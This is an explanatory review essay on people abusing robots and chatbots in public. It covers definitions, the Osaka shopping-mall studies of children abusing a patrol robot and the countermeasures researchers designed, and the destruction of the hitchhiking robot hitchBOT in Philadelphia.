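# Aggression and abuse directed at robots and AI agents in public: the evidence so far

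## What counts as abuse of a robot or chatbot

Robot abuse is behaviour toward a robot that would count as aggression, harassment or vandalism if someone aimed it at a person or at property. It includes insults, persistent obstruction, blows and destruction. Researchers also use the word "abuse" for software, since people swear at conversational agents, which are programs such as chatbots and voice assistants that converse in text or speech. The Business Times (2026), in *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first*, describes an incident in Los Angeles that involved both an insult and blows. Jag Gonzalez, 28, found a food delivery robot lying face down on a downtown pavement and set it upright. Three hours later, on another corner, he saw an unsteady pedestrian kicking the same robot. Gonzalez tried to stop him, but the man crouched, looked into the robot's LED eyes,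 said "You suck" and kicked it one last time.

Definitions of robot abuse differ largely in how much weight they give to the physical act and how much to the insult. When a man crouches down to insult a robot and then kicks it, the kick alone could pass for vandalism, since people kick vending machines too. But people seldom speak to a vending machine before kicking it. The insult makes sense only if the man took the robot, at least for that moment, for something that could be insulted.

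### Definitions

In *How safe are service robots in urban environments?* (2010), Salvini, Ciaravella and colleagues made an early attempt at a definition, using "bullying" to mean any improper and violent behaviour intended to damage a robot or impede its work. Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues used a more exact definition in *Why Do Children Abuse Robots?* (2015), for which they interviewed children who had bullied a robot in a Japanese shopping mall. As quoted by Improbable Research, a website about odd science, they defined abuse as "infringements on roles robots play or human-like characteristics", committed through frequently repeated verbal or behavioural offences.

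Under that definition, an act is abuse if it either infringes a robot's role or offends against its likeness to a person. Someone who keeps standing in a delivery robot's path infringes its role of carrying food to a door, even without touching it. Bending a robot's arm at the joint or swearing at it offends against its likeness to a person, whether or not the robot was working at the time.

Requiring repetition suits children who keep coming back, but it fits poorly with an adult who does all the damage at once. Dražen Brščić and colleagues, who studied children's abuse of a robot in a mall in the same year, avoided this problem. Their definition, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Violence against robots*, requires offensive action to be persistent but counts physical violence by itself, so one blow is enough. It also adds robots that resemble animals.

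More recent work tends to define abuse by resemblance. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) define it as actions against robots that resemble aggression between people. This definition no longer requires the act to be repeated, and it lets researchers draw on a century of psychology about why people hurt each other. It works less well for machines that look nothing like a person. Slashing a driverless taxi's tyres resembles vandalism more than anything people do to one another, which is the reason for comparing robot abuse with offences against property as well as against people. In *Rage against robots*, Oravec (2023) similarly separates attacks that treat the robot as somebody's property from those that treat it as a "personage". Defacing a robot can be either, since the owner has to pay for cleaning and onlookers may feel that somebody has humiliated the machine.

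Police use cruder categories than researchers do. After someone scrawled "DESTROY ME PLZ" on an Uber Eats robot in Philadelphia, police there told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that vandals could face a criminal mischief charge or a code violation, depending on the severity of the damage and the circumstances. Insults leave no damage to assess, so police records will omit much of what researchers count as abuse.

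This literature uses the word "abuse" without its usual implication that the victim suffers. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, state that robots cannot feel pain but object to abusing them for other reasons, because a damaged robot can endanger bystanders and because people who get used to mistreating something they respond to socially might treat humans the same way. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) likewise classes robots as tools but holds that the way people treat humanoid ones shapes attitudes and social norms. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, quoted in BBC Science Focus' *Robots are already with us*, argues that people who spend their free time torturing robots are failing to cultivate the traits that make for a good human life, even if they never go on to hurt anybody. The evidence on whether cruelty to machines leads to cruelty to people is thin.

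### Five kinds of act

Five kinds of behaviour, none with clear boundaries, recur in the reports: testing a robot out of curiosity, obstructing it, abusing it verbally, attacking it physically, and targeting it as political protest.

Curiosity accounts for much of the milder behaviour. In the field study *Too good to be true* (2024), some passers-by met a human experimenter and others met Nao, a small humanoid robot, with cookies and money on hand. Nobody abused the human, but 21 people stole cookies from the robot and nine touched it uninvited, eight of them pressing its power button repeatedly. When the robot objected ("Do not touch me"), two people quickly walked away, but most of the others found this funny and touched it more until the experimenters stepped in. The study counts all of this as abuse. That seems harsh for a first press of the button, which may only show curiosity about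 what the button did, but it is easier to defend once the robot has objected and the person has laughed and pressed again.

Obstruction means deliberately and repeatedly blocking a robot's path, but there is dispute over how many times a person must do this, and with what motive, for it to count as abuse. *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* (Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda, 2024) points out that a person may step in front of a moving robot once to see how it reacts, and that this sometimes turns into long and persistent obstruction. Motive is a further complication, because a robot's sensor would register a protester much as it registers a bored teenager. *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the arrest of a retired professor who was making a peaceful stand against the robots in her neighbourhood.

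For verbal abuse, the difficulty is deciding which remarks to count. Strait, Contreras and Duarte Vela (2018), in *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality*, classified messages sent to the Twitter accounts of two humanlike robots. They counted a message as abusive if its content was dehumanising, a category that included sexual objectification, racist stereotypes and threats of violence, but also general offensiveness such as calling the robot stupid. Calling a shop assistant stupid is abuse, but a user who says the same to a chatbot after its third wrong answer could be rudely criticising a product. A study that counts such remarks will report much more abuse than one that leaves them out.

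Even physical attacks on robots can be hard to classify as abuse. In February 2015 the robotics company Boston Dynamics published a video in which employees kicked its four-legged robot Spot to show how well it kept its balance. Bartneck and Keijsers report that many viewers saw this as abuse, and the company later added a disclaimer to its videos saying that such treatment "does not irritate or harm the robot". In 2007, staff at the technology site DVICE filmed themselves hitting a toy robot dinosaur called Pleo, smashing it against a table and strangling it until it stopped working. Strait and colleagues accept that testing how the toy would respond was a sensible purpose, but they take the staff's laughter throughout as a sign of a lack of empathy, which would make the treatment both a test and abuse.

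Another objection is that the word "abuse" prejudges attacks that may be a form of protest. At least six Waymo driverless taxis were damaged in Los Angeles in June 2025 during protests against immigration raids (Mathews, 2025, *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests*). The New Republic's *The Symbolic Power of Burning Waymo Robotaxis* held that the choice of driverless cars was deliberate. *Robot Vandalism* (2026), a conference paper that draws on the sociology of vandalism, argues that some such destruction is ideological or political, and that engineers are wrong to treat every case as senseless or malicious. The argument has force, but a political slogan doesn't establish a political motive. Three men in Sacramento filmed themselves toppling a delivery robot and slamming it on the pavement, and their clip, captioned "Protecting the world from AI",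 got nearly 2.5 million views. They may have meant the caption, or they may equally have chosen it to attract an audience.

A single encounter can progress through several of these kinds of abuse. Nishiwaki and colleagues describe obstruction as happening early, before shoving and hitting, and researchers call the shift from mild acts to physical violence escalation. Oravec also lists quieter forms of attack, such as hacking a robot or deliberately withholding attention it needs, though she concedes that it is hard to call neglect an attack without knowing the situation well.

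### Why people respond to machines socially

Explanations of this behaviour usually start with the "media equation", also called "computers are social actors", which Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass set out in a 1996 book named after the first term. The idea is that people apply social rules to machines, largely without thinking, whenever the machines give enough social cues. In one early experiment, people who had worked with a computer rated it more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, as though to spare its feelings. Social robots, which are designed to interact with people through speech, gesture or a face, give far more social cues than a 1990s desktop.

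People who apply social rules to machines can carry over the rules for snubbing people, teasing them and taking out a bad day on somebody weaker, as well as the rules for good manners. Robots also lack much of what restrains people from behaving badly toward each other. Bartneck and Keijsers call them in many ways an ideal target because they are plainly subordinate, nobody expects them to retaliate, and they feel no pain. The equation of machines with people is therefore only approximate. Strait and colleagues write that people do treat machines like people, but empathise less with a robot than with a human, and less still when the robot looks more mechanical.

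A theory that allows for both kindness and cruelty toward robots cannot by itself predict which a given robot will receive. Three further concepts are supposed to make that prediction possible.

Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities to something that is not human. Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel (2021), in *Pay Them No Mind*, trace it to three sources. Humanlike features, such as a voice, prompt people to draw on what they know about humans. Imagining that an erratic machine wants something makes it easier to predict. Lonely people look to machines for company. People may anthropomorphize automatically at first, then correct themselves a moment later because they know the thing is a machine.

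Mind attribution, the extent to which a person credits a robot or agent with thoughts and feelings, is narrower than anthropomorphism. Someone can anthropomorphize a delivery robot by calling it "little guy" and still, if asked, deny that it feels anything.

Dehumanisation, the denial of human qualities to a target, is a concept from research on cruelty between people. Most people want to think well of themselves, which is harder when they knowingly hurt a creature that thinks and feels. According to the work that Keijsers and colleagues review, aggressors get round this conflict by first coming to see the victim as slightly less capable of thinking and feeling. *Mindless Robots get Bullied* (2018) similarly found that the less mind participants attributed to a virtual robot, the more aggressive their replies were. *From Fiction to Friction* (Ouellette, 2025) applies the psychologist Nick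 Haslam's model of dehumanisation to delivery robots.

Applying the concept of dehumanisation to robots is a little awkward. Between people, dehumanisation involves self-deception, because aggressors have a motive to deny their victim's feelings and are badly wrong when they do. Someone who thinks a delivery robot has no feelings is, as far as anyone can tell, correct. Attributing little mind to a robot might then remove a reason for restraint without any self-deception. Causation could also run the other way, if people who have just insulted a machine rate its mind lower to excuse themselves.

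Keijsers and colleagues describe a paradox in which perceiving a mind in a robot ought to protect it but also makes it worth bullying, because bullying requires a target that one can intimidate or humiliate. Experts disagree about whether a more human appearance would help. Ryan Calo, a law professor, suggested in Tech Policy Lab's *Waymos’ lack of humanity may help rationalize violence, Co-Director says* (2025) that people find driverless taxis easy to attack because the cars do not look like people. In *When your boss is a robot*, Yam, Goh and colleagues (2022) found that workers were more spiteful toward robot supervisors that seemed more human. Both could be right if spite and insults require a target that seems like a person and setting fire to a car does not.

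### Circumstances or character

The man in Los Angeles may have been drunk, or annoyed that the robot was in his way. He may also be someone who attacks anything that can't fight back. The central question about robot abuse is whether the evidence points to the situation, the person's character, or both.

A situational explanation attributes abuse to circumstances, such as the presence of companions, a lack of supervision or a robot blocking the pavement. If this is right, abusers should be much like other passers-by. Incidents should cluster where robots travel unattended, get in people's way and encounter groups of friends. The same people should stop when the circumstances change. Knowing that someone once kicked a robot should be of little help in predicting how they treat their colleagues.

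Dispositional explanations attribute abuse to a person's lasting traits. If this is right, a fairly small number of people should commit a large share of the abuse, against different machines and in different places, and should also be crueller than average to humans. Members of the public often reason this way. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, showed people videos of robot mistreatment, and one viewer asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" The question is fair, but the viewers knew nothing about how the men in the videos behaved toward children.

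The prediction about humans is less decisive than it looks. Strait and colleagues compared what people tweeted at robots with what the same people tweeted around that time. They note that a match could mean the person has an antisocial personality, or that a temporary circumstance, such as a foul mood that week, made them hostile to everyone. Telling these explanations apart requires measuring the same person months apart.

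Differences in how coworkers treat a robot are ambiguous for a similar reason. Strait and colleagues cite a delivery robot in medical settings that some staff locked away when they could, while others used it to make their daily routine more efficient. The difference could be due to temperament, or the robot may have saved work for some staff and made work for the rest.

Political attacks don't fit either account well. *Robot Vandalism* objects to explanations based only on individual psychology or the robot's design. A situational account can meet this objection only by broadening "circumstances" to include a city's politics. It would then have to predict more attacks after events such as immigration raids, as well as when robots are unsupervised and when people are with friends.

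Character and circumstances can also interact. Being in a crowd of friends might make almost everyone slightly more likely to shove a robot, and a few people much more likely. Under close supervision those few would behave like everyone else, so a study in a well-guarded lobby could miss the difference in character. The best evidence would come from observing the same people in different settings. If a man kicks a delivery robot when he is with friends on Saturday night but steps round it on Monday morning, he is responding to the circumstances. If he kicks it again on Monday, when he is alone and the pavement is clear, his friends' presence on Saturday explains very little of his behaviour.

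## Children and a robot in a Japanese shopping mall

The most closely observed abuse of a robot in public took place in a shopping complex in Osaka, where researchers from several Japanese institutes had a humanoid robot patrol the corridors. The robot, Robovie 2, has wheels, a head and two arms. Kate Darling, who researches robot ethics, describes its routine in IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*. The robot, which an operator controlled remotely, politely asked anyone in its way to step aside, and if they stayed put, it drove off in the opposite direction.

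Kanda (2023), in *Moral interaction for social robots*, looks back on his group's research and reports that most users received social robots well, while some bullied them. In the Osaka mall, most of the trouble came from groups of unsupervised children, who deliberately blocked the robot's path. One child called it an idiot eight times. Improbable Research's *Little Kids versus (slightly bigger) Robots* (2015) quotes the researchers' list of physical acts, which includes kicking, punching, folding the robot's arms and bending the joints of its arm and head. According to IEEE Spectrum, on a couple of occasions a child pounded the robot's head with a bottle.

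The robot's polite responses may have encouraged some of this. A six-year-old could make it talk by stepping in front of it, and make it turn round and leave by standing still. Children that age control little else in a shopping mall, so the appeal of controlling the robot might explain much of the obstruction, though it explains the incident with the bottle less well.

### Escaping before the abuse starts

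Brščić and colleagues wanted the robot to leave before any abuse began, so it had to detect a risky situation while everyone was still behaving well.

The researchers used their observations in the mall to build a statistical model of when children abuse the robot. Abuse happened mainly when children were in groups and no adults were near. The robot therefore estimates the probability of abuse from the length of the interaction, the density of pedestrians in the area, and whether the people present are shorter or taller than 1.4 metres. Height is a crude proxy for age, since a tall eleven-year-old counts as an adult, but the children whom Nomura and colleagues interviewed about attacking the robot were all between five and nine, and few children that young are taller than 1.4 metres.

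If two children stop the robot in a busy corridor with their parents beside them, the crowd and the tall people both keep the estimate low, and the robot carries on. If the children are still there some minutes later, and their parents and the other shoppers have left, the estimate goes up.

The researchers combined this model with a pedestrian simulator so that the robot could estimate the risk in advance. When the risk is high, the robot changes course toward a busier area or a taller person. An adult should then be nearby to step in if the children follow.

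When Brščić and colleagues tested the escape system in the mall, abuse became less frequent. But the robot could not do its job while it was escaping, because it had to leave the corridor it was patrolling. Nishiwaki and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the escape system, concede that it "was still not solving the disruption to the robot's work". The system also treats every short person as a possible threat, although most children who meet a mall robot do it no harm. A robot meant to hand leaflets to families would therefore move away from the people it was supposed to serve.

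Abuse fell after the researchers changed the robot's behavior, which is evidence about the causes of abuse as well as a practical result. It is less clear which effect of the change reduced the abuse. A robot that heads for adults gets more supervision, but it also spends less time near children, so they have fewer chances to abuse it. Separating these effects would require counting abuse per minute that the robot spent within reach of children.

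### The children's own reasons

Over 13 days, Nomura and colleagues approached children who had seriously abused the robot, including by physical contact, and obtained 23 valid interviews about why they did it. The most common reason was enjoyment, which eight children (35%) gave. Five (22%) said they were curious about how the robot would react, and four (17%) said other children had prompted them. With so few children, two or three different answers could have changed the order.

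The researchers also asked the children how they saw the robot. Seventeen of the 23 (74%) described it as human-like and three (13%) as machine-like. About half believed it could perceive what they were doing to it.

These answers make it unlikely that the children hit the robot because they thought it was just an object. Darling thinks most of them saw it as lifelike and abused it anyway. She says this fits some research on children's cruelty to animals, and suggests that people may learn empathy for other creatures as they grow up. She contrasts the mall with an informal test by the radio programme Radiolab, which asked children to hold a Barbie doll, a live hamster and a Furby (a furry talking toy robot) upside down. They held the Barbie for a long time and quickly released the hamster. The Furby protested loudly, and the children said they worried about hurting it even though they knew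 it was a toy. An adult was there asking those children to do it, while most of the children who attacked Robovie were with other children and no adult.

The biggest weakness of the interviews is that Nomura and colleagues spoke only to children who had attacked the robot, so there is no comparison group. Of these children, 74% called the robot human-like, but if the same share of children who walked politely past would have said so, the figure does not help explain why some children hit it. Adults in *Mindless Robots get Bullied* were more aggressive the less mind they attributed to a virtual robot. The same could be true of children in the mall, even though most of the attackers called Robovie human-like, if the other children attributed even more mind to it.

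A five-year-old who calls the robot "human-like" may only mean that it had arms and a head. Believing that a robot can perceive a punch is also different from believing that the punch hurts, since a burglar alarm can detect a break-in without feeling anything. According to IEEE Spectrum, half the children said that their behaviour was "stressful or painful" for the robot, which is a much stronger belief. A child might well agree that the robot perceives a punch, or that it feels pain, if a serious adult asked.

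A longer interview can help establish whether a child who says a robot has feelings means it, because the interviewer can ask the same thing in several ways. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) interviewed 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 for 50 minutes each, after a 15-minute session with Robovie that ended when an experimenter put the robot in a closet over its stated objections. A six-year-old who has just been hitting a robot in a shopping mall, with friends waiting, is unlikely to sit through an interview that long.

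Embarrassment probably affected the answers less than one might expect. A child who wanted to look good would have said "curious", but more children admitted to enjoying themselves than gave that answer. I am more doubtful about the answers on other children's influence. People of any age are poor at noticing how much their companions affect them, so a child who hit the robot because two friends were laughing might truthfully report that it was fun.

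### How mild abuse turned into violence

Video avoids some of these problems because it records who did what and in what order. Yamada, Kanda and Tomita (2023), in *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children*, began with nine children who had seriously abused the robot and followed each one from the first encounter until they left. They used the Trajectory Equifinality Model, a qualitative method that charts the different routes people take to the same end point. From what the nine routes had in common, they built a model with four stages: approach, mild abuse, physical abuse and severe abuse. For each stage they identified "social guides", things other people did that seemed to push a child into it.

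All nine children became violent, so their cases show how a full escalation unfolds but not how many other children got bored and left. The researchers therefore coded two much larger sets of recordings to check whether children were more likely to enter a stage when the matching social influence was present.

| Stage | Social influence | Children in the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Other children are already there | 522 visitors to the area, in 12 hours of recordings |
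| Mild abuse | Another child is committing mild abuse | The same 522 |
| Physical abuse | Another child is physically abusing the robot | The same 522 |
| Severe abuse | Another child joins in the action | 363 physical abusers, in 40 hours of recordings |
| Severe abuse | Others encourage the child | The same 363 |

All five influences correlated with the children's behaviour. This suggests that companions played a larger role than the interviews indicated, since only four of the 23 children gave them as their reason.

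The two sets of recordings also give a rough estimate of how common violence was. One set had about 44 child visitors an hour, and the other had about nine physical abusers an hour. If both sets were equally busy, around one in five children who entered the area physically abused the robot. The real share could be much lower if the researchers chose the 40 hours because they contained a lot of abuse. But if it was anywhere near one in five, a few unusually cruel children could not have been responsible for most of the abuse.

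The correlations do not establish that one child's kick causes another's. Children go to malls with their friends, and friends tend to resemble each other, so two rough children may kick the same robot without either influencing the other. Friends at the mall also share their surroundings, so if the nearest parent goes into a shop, every child in the group becomes freer to misbehave at once. The abuse may also cause the encouragement, since a child hitting a robot hard attracts spectators, and some of them will cheer. The order of events on video can help with this last problem but not the other two.

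Children in a group are also not independent observations. If three friends attack the robot together, each counts as a case of abuse but also influences the other two. The 363 children therefore provide less information than 363 strangers would.

It is unknown how much of the correlation in the mall comes from imitation, and how much from friends being alike or parents being absent. An experiment could settle this by randomly choosing which children see somebody else attack the robot first. Albert Bandura's 1961 Bobo doll experiments did something similar with an inflatable doll, and children who had watched an adult attack it copied the aggression. Some of this effect probably carries over to robots.

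### A dropped leaflet

One of the people who abused a robot handing out leaflets in the mall later helped it. This surprised the researchers, so they looked for other cases of people helping it. Yamada, Kanda and Tomita (2024), in *Qualitative Research of Robot-Helping Behaviors in a Field Trial*, searched 72.25 hours of video and found that the robot dropped a leaflet 47 times and that somebody helped on 19 of those occasions.

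They traced those 19 cases with the same route-charting method. The helpers had first paid attention to the robot, then interacted with it, then noticed that it had dropped something. Both abusive and non-abusive interaction led to helping. The presence of companions encouraged people to take an interest in the robot, but people were more likely to help if nobody else was around when the leaflet fell.

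Disposition alone does not easily explain why someone who had mistreated the robot treated it kindly soon afterwards. Being alone seems to have made kindness easier. Still, the help may have had more to do with attention than with a change in attitude. A person who has spent five minutes bothering a robot is more likely to be looking at it when it drops a leaflet than a shopper who ignored it. Picking up a piece of paper also takes little effort. With 19 cases, the study can show that abusers sometimes help, but not how often they help compared with everyone else.

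### Shelly, the robot that hides

Escaping gets the robot away from the children but doesn't change how they behave. Other researchers have tried to make abuse less attractive while the robot stays where it is. According to Nishiwaki and colleagues, simple appeals did not work well in the mall, whether the words were polite, strong or emotional. Another team's attempts to provoke pity did no better.

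In South Korea, a team from Naver Labs and two universities built Shelly, a robot tortoise large enough for five to seven children to play with at once. Ku, Choi and colleagues (2018, *Shelly, a Tortoise-Like Robot for One-to-Many Interaction with Children*) intended it for places such as amusement parks and kindergartens. Sensors in the shell detect touches and impacts. Shelly responds to gentle handling by showing coloured lights and wiggling its head and limbs. If a child hits, kicks or lifts Shelly, it pulls its head and limbs into the shell, switches off its lights and does nothing for 14 seconds.

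IEEE Spectrum's *Robotic Tortoise Helps Kids to Learn That Robot Abuse Is a Bad Thing* reports that children abused the robot significantly less when it hid for 14 seconds than when it did not hide at all. When the team cut the hiding time to 7 seconds, abuse increased because children treated the hiding as a reward. At 28 seconds, they got bored and left. The companion paper, *Designing Shelly, a Robot Capable of Assessing and Restraining Children's Robot Abusing Behaviors*, claims success only for "an appropriate operating time".

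Before the children played, an adult told them that Shelly would get scared and hide if they abused it. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to the adult's warning. The warning is less likely to explain why a 14-second pause worked and a 7-second one did not, so the pause itself probably mattered.

Jason Choi of Naver Labs argued in the same article that verbal warnings and escapes fail because they excite children's curiosity and invite more abuse, whereas stopping all interaction removes the fun. His team had seen warning sounds fail on another of its robots. His view of escaping seems to contradict the results of Brščić and colleagues, who reduced abuse by having the robot escape. Both may be right, because a robot that leaves early avoids the children, while one that leaves after a child has started hitting it gives them something to chase.

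As in Osaka, Choi's team saw one child start to beat the robot, in this case Shelly's shell, and others join in. But they also saw children restrain each other. When Shelly stopped playing because of one child's blows, the others complained, and children who had met it before introduced it as a tortoise "that you shouldn't hit but pet". Hitting Shelly spoiled the game for everyone, whereas hitting Robovie entertained the group, so whether companions make abuse more or less likely may depend on what they stand to lose.

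It is unclear how much this would help a working robot. A patrol robot that shuts down for 14 seconds stops patrolling, and it offers children no game to miss. But a patrol robot would benefit if children got bored and left, even though this was a failure for Shelly. Choi believed that children who learned not to hit Shelly also learned not to hit other robots, but his team did not test this.

### An angry robot

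Once several children are attacking a robot, they are very hard to stop, so Yamada and her coworkers recommended preventing the first child's first abusive act. Nishiwaki and colleagues followed that suggestion by testing whether a robot could deter a single child by acting angry.

They showed ten members of their laboratory videos of the abuse in the mall and asked how they would behave in the robot's place. The answers fell into three types of anger. The *furious* version of the robot turned from side to side, swung an arm as if to shake the child off, and spoke faster, louder and at a higher pitch ("Get out of the way, now!"). The *quiet* version looked down, lowered its pitch and moved an arm as if swinging a clenched fist. The *scolding* version pointed at the child and lectured in sentences made slightly too difficult for children. A fourth version stayed calm and repeated its request.

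The robot's displayed anger depended on a score between 0 and 100, which rose by 2 points for every second that a child blocked it and fell by half a point for every second that the way was clear. It showed mild anger from 65 points and strong anger from 95. A child who blocked a robot with a score of 0 would hear ordinary requests for 32.5 seconds, then mild anger for 15 seconds, and then strong anger. After reaching 100 points, the robot needed 70 undisturbed seconds to get back to 65.

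The experiment used 23 children aged seven to nine, each of whom met all four versions. Between rounds of arithmetic, they had six-minute breaks in a room where a Robovie was driving back and forth. It was the same machine every time, with a different hat and name tag. A student who did not know the researchers' hypotheses acted as a confederate. He stood in front of the robot, asked the child to try it too, and withdrew to a corner once the child had seen how the robot reacted. If the child wasn't interacting with the robot after three minutes, or again after five, he offered encouragement. The researchers counted only obstructions made while he was sitting in the corner.

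Left to themselves, the children obstructed the calm robot an average of 4.65 times and the furious one 2.91 times, a 37% reduction that was statistically significant in a pairwise comparison (p = .011). Quiet and scolding anger did not significantly reduce the number of obstructions, and no version of the robot significantly changed the total time the children spent obstructing it.

Nishiwaki and colleagues suspect that the furious robot worked because it was scary. In interviews, nine children called it scary, but seven said the same of the scolding robot, so this explanation has only weak support. Perceived intelligence does not seem to explain the difference. Earlier work by Bartneck and Hu suggested that people abuse intelligent-looking robots less, but the children rated the furious robot as less intelligent than the scolding one.

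The interviews also fit what Nomura and colleagues heard in the mall. Fifteen of the 23 children said at least some of the robots looked troubled, and 13 expressed curiosity or amusement at the robots' behavior. One child expressed both feelings: "I felt sorry for [the robot], but I give priority to curiosity". A robot's anger may therefore attract some of the children it is meant to deter. One child said the furious robot had thrilled them the most.

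A more basic objection is that the children may not have been abusing the robot, because an adult had asked them to stand in its way. Nishiwaki and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that children in the mall also tended to start after seeing others do it, and that most children in the laboratory ignored the confederate once he sat down. This is only partly convincing, because another child's bad example is different from an adult's permission, and a frightening robot may have made some children less willing to do what the adult had suggested. The experiment also tested children one at a time, so it cannot show how a group of friends would react to a furious robot, which they might find entertaining.

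There are reasons for a robot not to show anger even if it works, and Nishiwaki and colleagues leave open whether it should. They suggest that limited anger might be justified in a school if abuse of a robot would otherwise encourage bullying, provided that parents and teachers agreed. They also consider the view that robots should never frighten people, and that adults should teach children to leave robots alone, as they teach them not to mistreat animals. People rarely blame a dog for getting angry when someone keeps poking it, but a robot's anger is a design decision rather than an evolved form of self-protection, and it is unclear who would be responsible if the robot badly frightened a child.

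The children also differed greatly. Four of them spent less than ten seconds in front of the robot across all four sessions, while others obstructed it at length, however angry it acted. One lay down in its path and pretended to sleep. All the children had the same room, robot and invitation, so circumstances alone do not easily explain the difference. It could reflect lasting character, or just shyness with an unfamiliar adult that afternoon.

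## Adults and single robots: hitchBOT, security robots and small field trials

The evidence about adults is much patchier than the evidence from Osaka, where researchers had many hours of video of children meeting the same robot. Most of it consists of single attacks that made the news because someone found the damage or the police made an arrest, plus a few small field studies that weren't mainly about abuse. The most famous attack, on a hitchhiking robot called hitchBOT, is also among the least understood.

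### hitchBOT's journeys

David Harris Smith and Frauke Zeller, two researchers at Canadian universities, built hitchBOT to cross Canada by getting lifts from strangers. In *hitchBOT* (2017), they compare this to throwing a message in a bottle into the sea. They wanted to know whether a robot could trust humans, and hoped to start a public discussion about exaggerated fears of strangers. Smith had hitchhiked at least 10,000 km around Canada in the 1970s and had mostly enjoyed it.

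HitchBOT could not move by itself. Fraser, Zeller and colleagues (2019), in *How do we feel when a robot dies?*, describe a plastic bin wrapped in solar panels, with foam pool noodles for arms and legs, rubber boots, and LED screens that displayed a face. It was about the size of a five-year-old, and its makers wanted it to look playful and harmless. It could hold a simple conversation and report its position by GPS, but a human wrote its tweets.

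In the summer of 2014, hitchBOT travelled from Halifax, on Canada's Atlantic coast, to Victoria, on the Pacific, in 26 days. It got 18 lifts, according to *hitchBOT*, a page from the Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum, the German museum that now exhibits the robot's twin. People took hitchBOT to a First Nations pow-wow, a wedding and several pubs along the way, and nobody damaged it. Smith and Zeller say the journey was 6,000 km long, while Fraser and colleagues, who include both of them, say it was more than 10,000 km. Detours might explain the difference.

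The twin set out from Munich in February 2015 and travelled around Germany for ten days, then spent three weeks in the Netherlands that June. According to HeraldNet's *Hitchhiking robot destroyed in Philadelphia*, it began its United States trip in Marblehead, Massachusetts, on 17 July, bound for San Francisco.

The American trip began slowly, and followers complained on Twitter that nobody was helping the robot leave Massachusetts. People did take it to a Red Sox baseball game, out to sea and to Times Square in New York. When it reached Philadelphia two weeks after setting out, it was only about 500 km from Marblehead.

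### The attack and the fake video

Jesse Wellens and Ed Bassmaster, two local video bloggers known for pranks, had the last known contact with hitchBOT. CBS News (2015) reports that its last companions asked a taxi driver the fare to Washington, the robot's next destination. They seemed willing to pay the $350 but did not trust the driver to complete the trip, so they left the robot at Elfreth's Alley, a historic street. Wellens said he put it on a bench there between 4:30 and 5 a.m. on Saturday 1 August, according to the Press Herald, a Maine newspaper.

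Later that day somebody sent the makers a photograph of the remains. In *The Death and Lives of hitchBOT* (2017), Smith and Zeller write that unknown assailants had torn off the robot's arms, broken its legs, gutted its electronics and removed its head, and nobody has found the head since.

On the Monday, Wellens posted what he said was surveillance footage of a man in a Philadelphia Eagles shirt kicking the robot at about 5:46 a.m. Kedmey reported it as genuine in Time magazine. Gizmodo's *Here’s Video of the Jerk Who Killed hitchBOT* acknowledged that the man's motive was hard to know but said he "clearly has some anger issues". The site later added to the headline that the video was a hoax.

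WHYY's *Philly pranksters admit hitchBOT video was hoax* (2015) explains how the hoax was exposed. No surveillance camera had a view of the bench, and the footage came from Wellens and Bassmaster, who made pranks for a living. The two men then released a second video that showed them staging the first, with replica arms made of pool noodles and gardening gloves from Walmart. They denied destroying the real robot. Its makers said they had no interest in finding the culprit or pressing charges.

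Gizmodo's remark about anger attributes the attack to the attacker's disposition, based on a few seconds of acting. Without the video, the only evidence is that the robot was alone on a bench before dawn, and the condition of its remains. The missing electronics suggest theft, which may have had nothing to do with attitudes toward robots. But the arms were pool noodles with no resale value, so a thief had little reason to tear them off. One person may also have taken the parts and another done the rest of the damage.

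### What one attack can show

The attack on hitchBOT badly damaged Philadelphia's reputation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *hitchBOT was decapitated on this week in Philly history* (2026) recalls how late-night television and the New York papers mocked the city, and the Inquirer mentioned hitchBOT again when people in Philadelphia interfered with delivery robots in March 2026. We can learn almost nothing about the city from this one attack, because the robot was there only briefly and nobody knows whether the attacker was a local.

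The attack on hitchBOT is also weak evidence about the general risk. The two hitchBOTs spent about 72 days on the road between them, and the attack came at the end. If the daily risk had been constant, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about one attack every three weeks to one every seven or eight years. That range is too wide to show a robot company how often to expect an attack.

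Smith and Zeller discuss the danger in terms of character. They cite a Swedish study in which 1% of the population committed most violent crimes, and reason that any stranger has a one in 100 chance of being potentially violent. At that rate, the chance of meeting at least one such person in 300 independent encounters is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. HitchBOT must have come across far more than 300 people in pubs, at a baseball game and in Times Square, so it had probably met potentially violent people many times before the attack in Philadelphia. Even if the attacker had a violent character, that alone doesn't explain why nobody had attacked the robot earlier.

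Circumstances could explain it. In a car or at a wedding, hitchBOT was with someone who had chosen to bring it, but in Elfreth's Alley it was alone in the dark. It had also waited alone for lifts, though, and a fair comparison would require knowing how many hours it spent doing so and in what sort of place.

hitchBOT's journeys suggest that many strangers will look after a helpless robot, at least when it is famous and fun to carry around. They also suggest that a harmless appearance does not reliably protect a robot, since hitchBOT was destroyed even though it looked about as unthreatening as a robot can.

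### Mourning on Twitter

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Traveling Canadian robot destroyed in Philly* (2015) reported that Smith and Zeller had told the Associated Press they were overwhelmed by offers to revive the robot. To measure the wider reaction, Fraser and colleagues collected tweets that mentioned hitchBOT's account. They removed plain retweets, duplicates, the robot's own messages and some other tweets, which left 63,632. Of these, 71% were posted after the attack. The researchers then counted words that a standard dictionary associates with particular emotions.

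Words linked to anger were 4.7 times as common after the attack as before, words linked to disgust 3.8 times and words linked to sadness 3.6 times. "Destroyed", which people would also say of a car, appeared 3,061 times, but "murder" appeared 413 times. Fraser and colleagues think these emotions were more intense than what people would feel about simple property damage.

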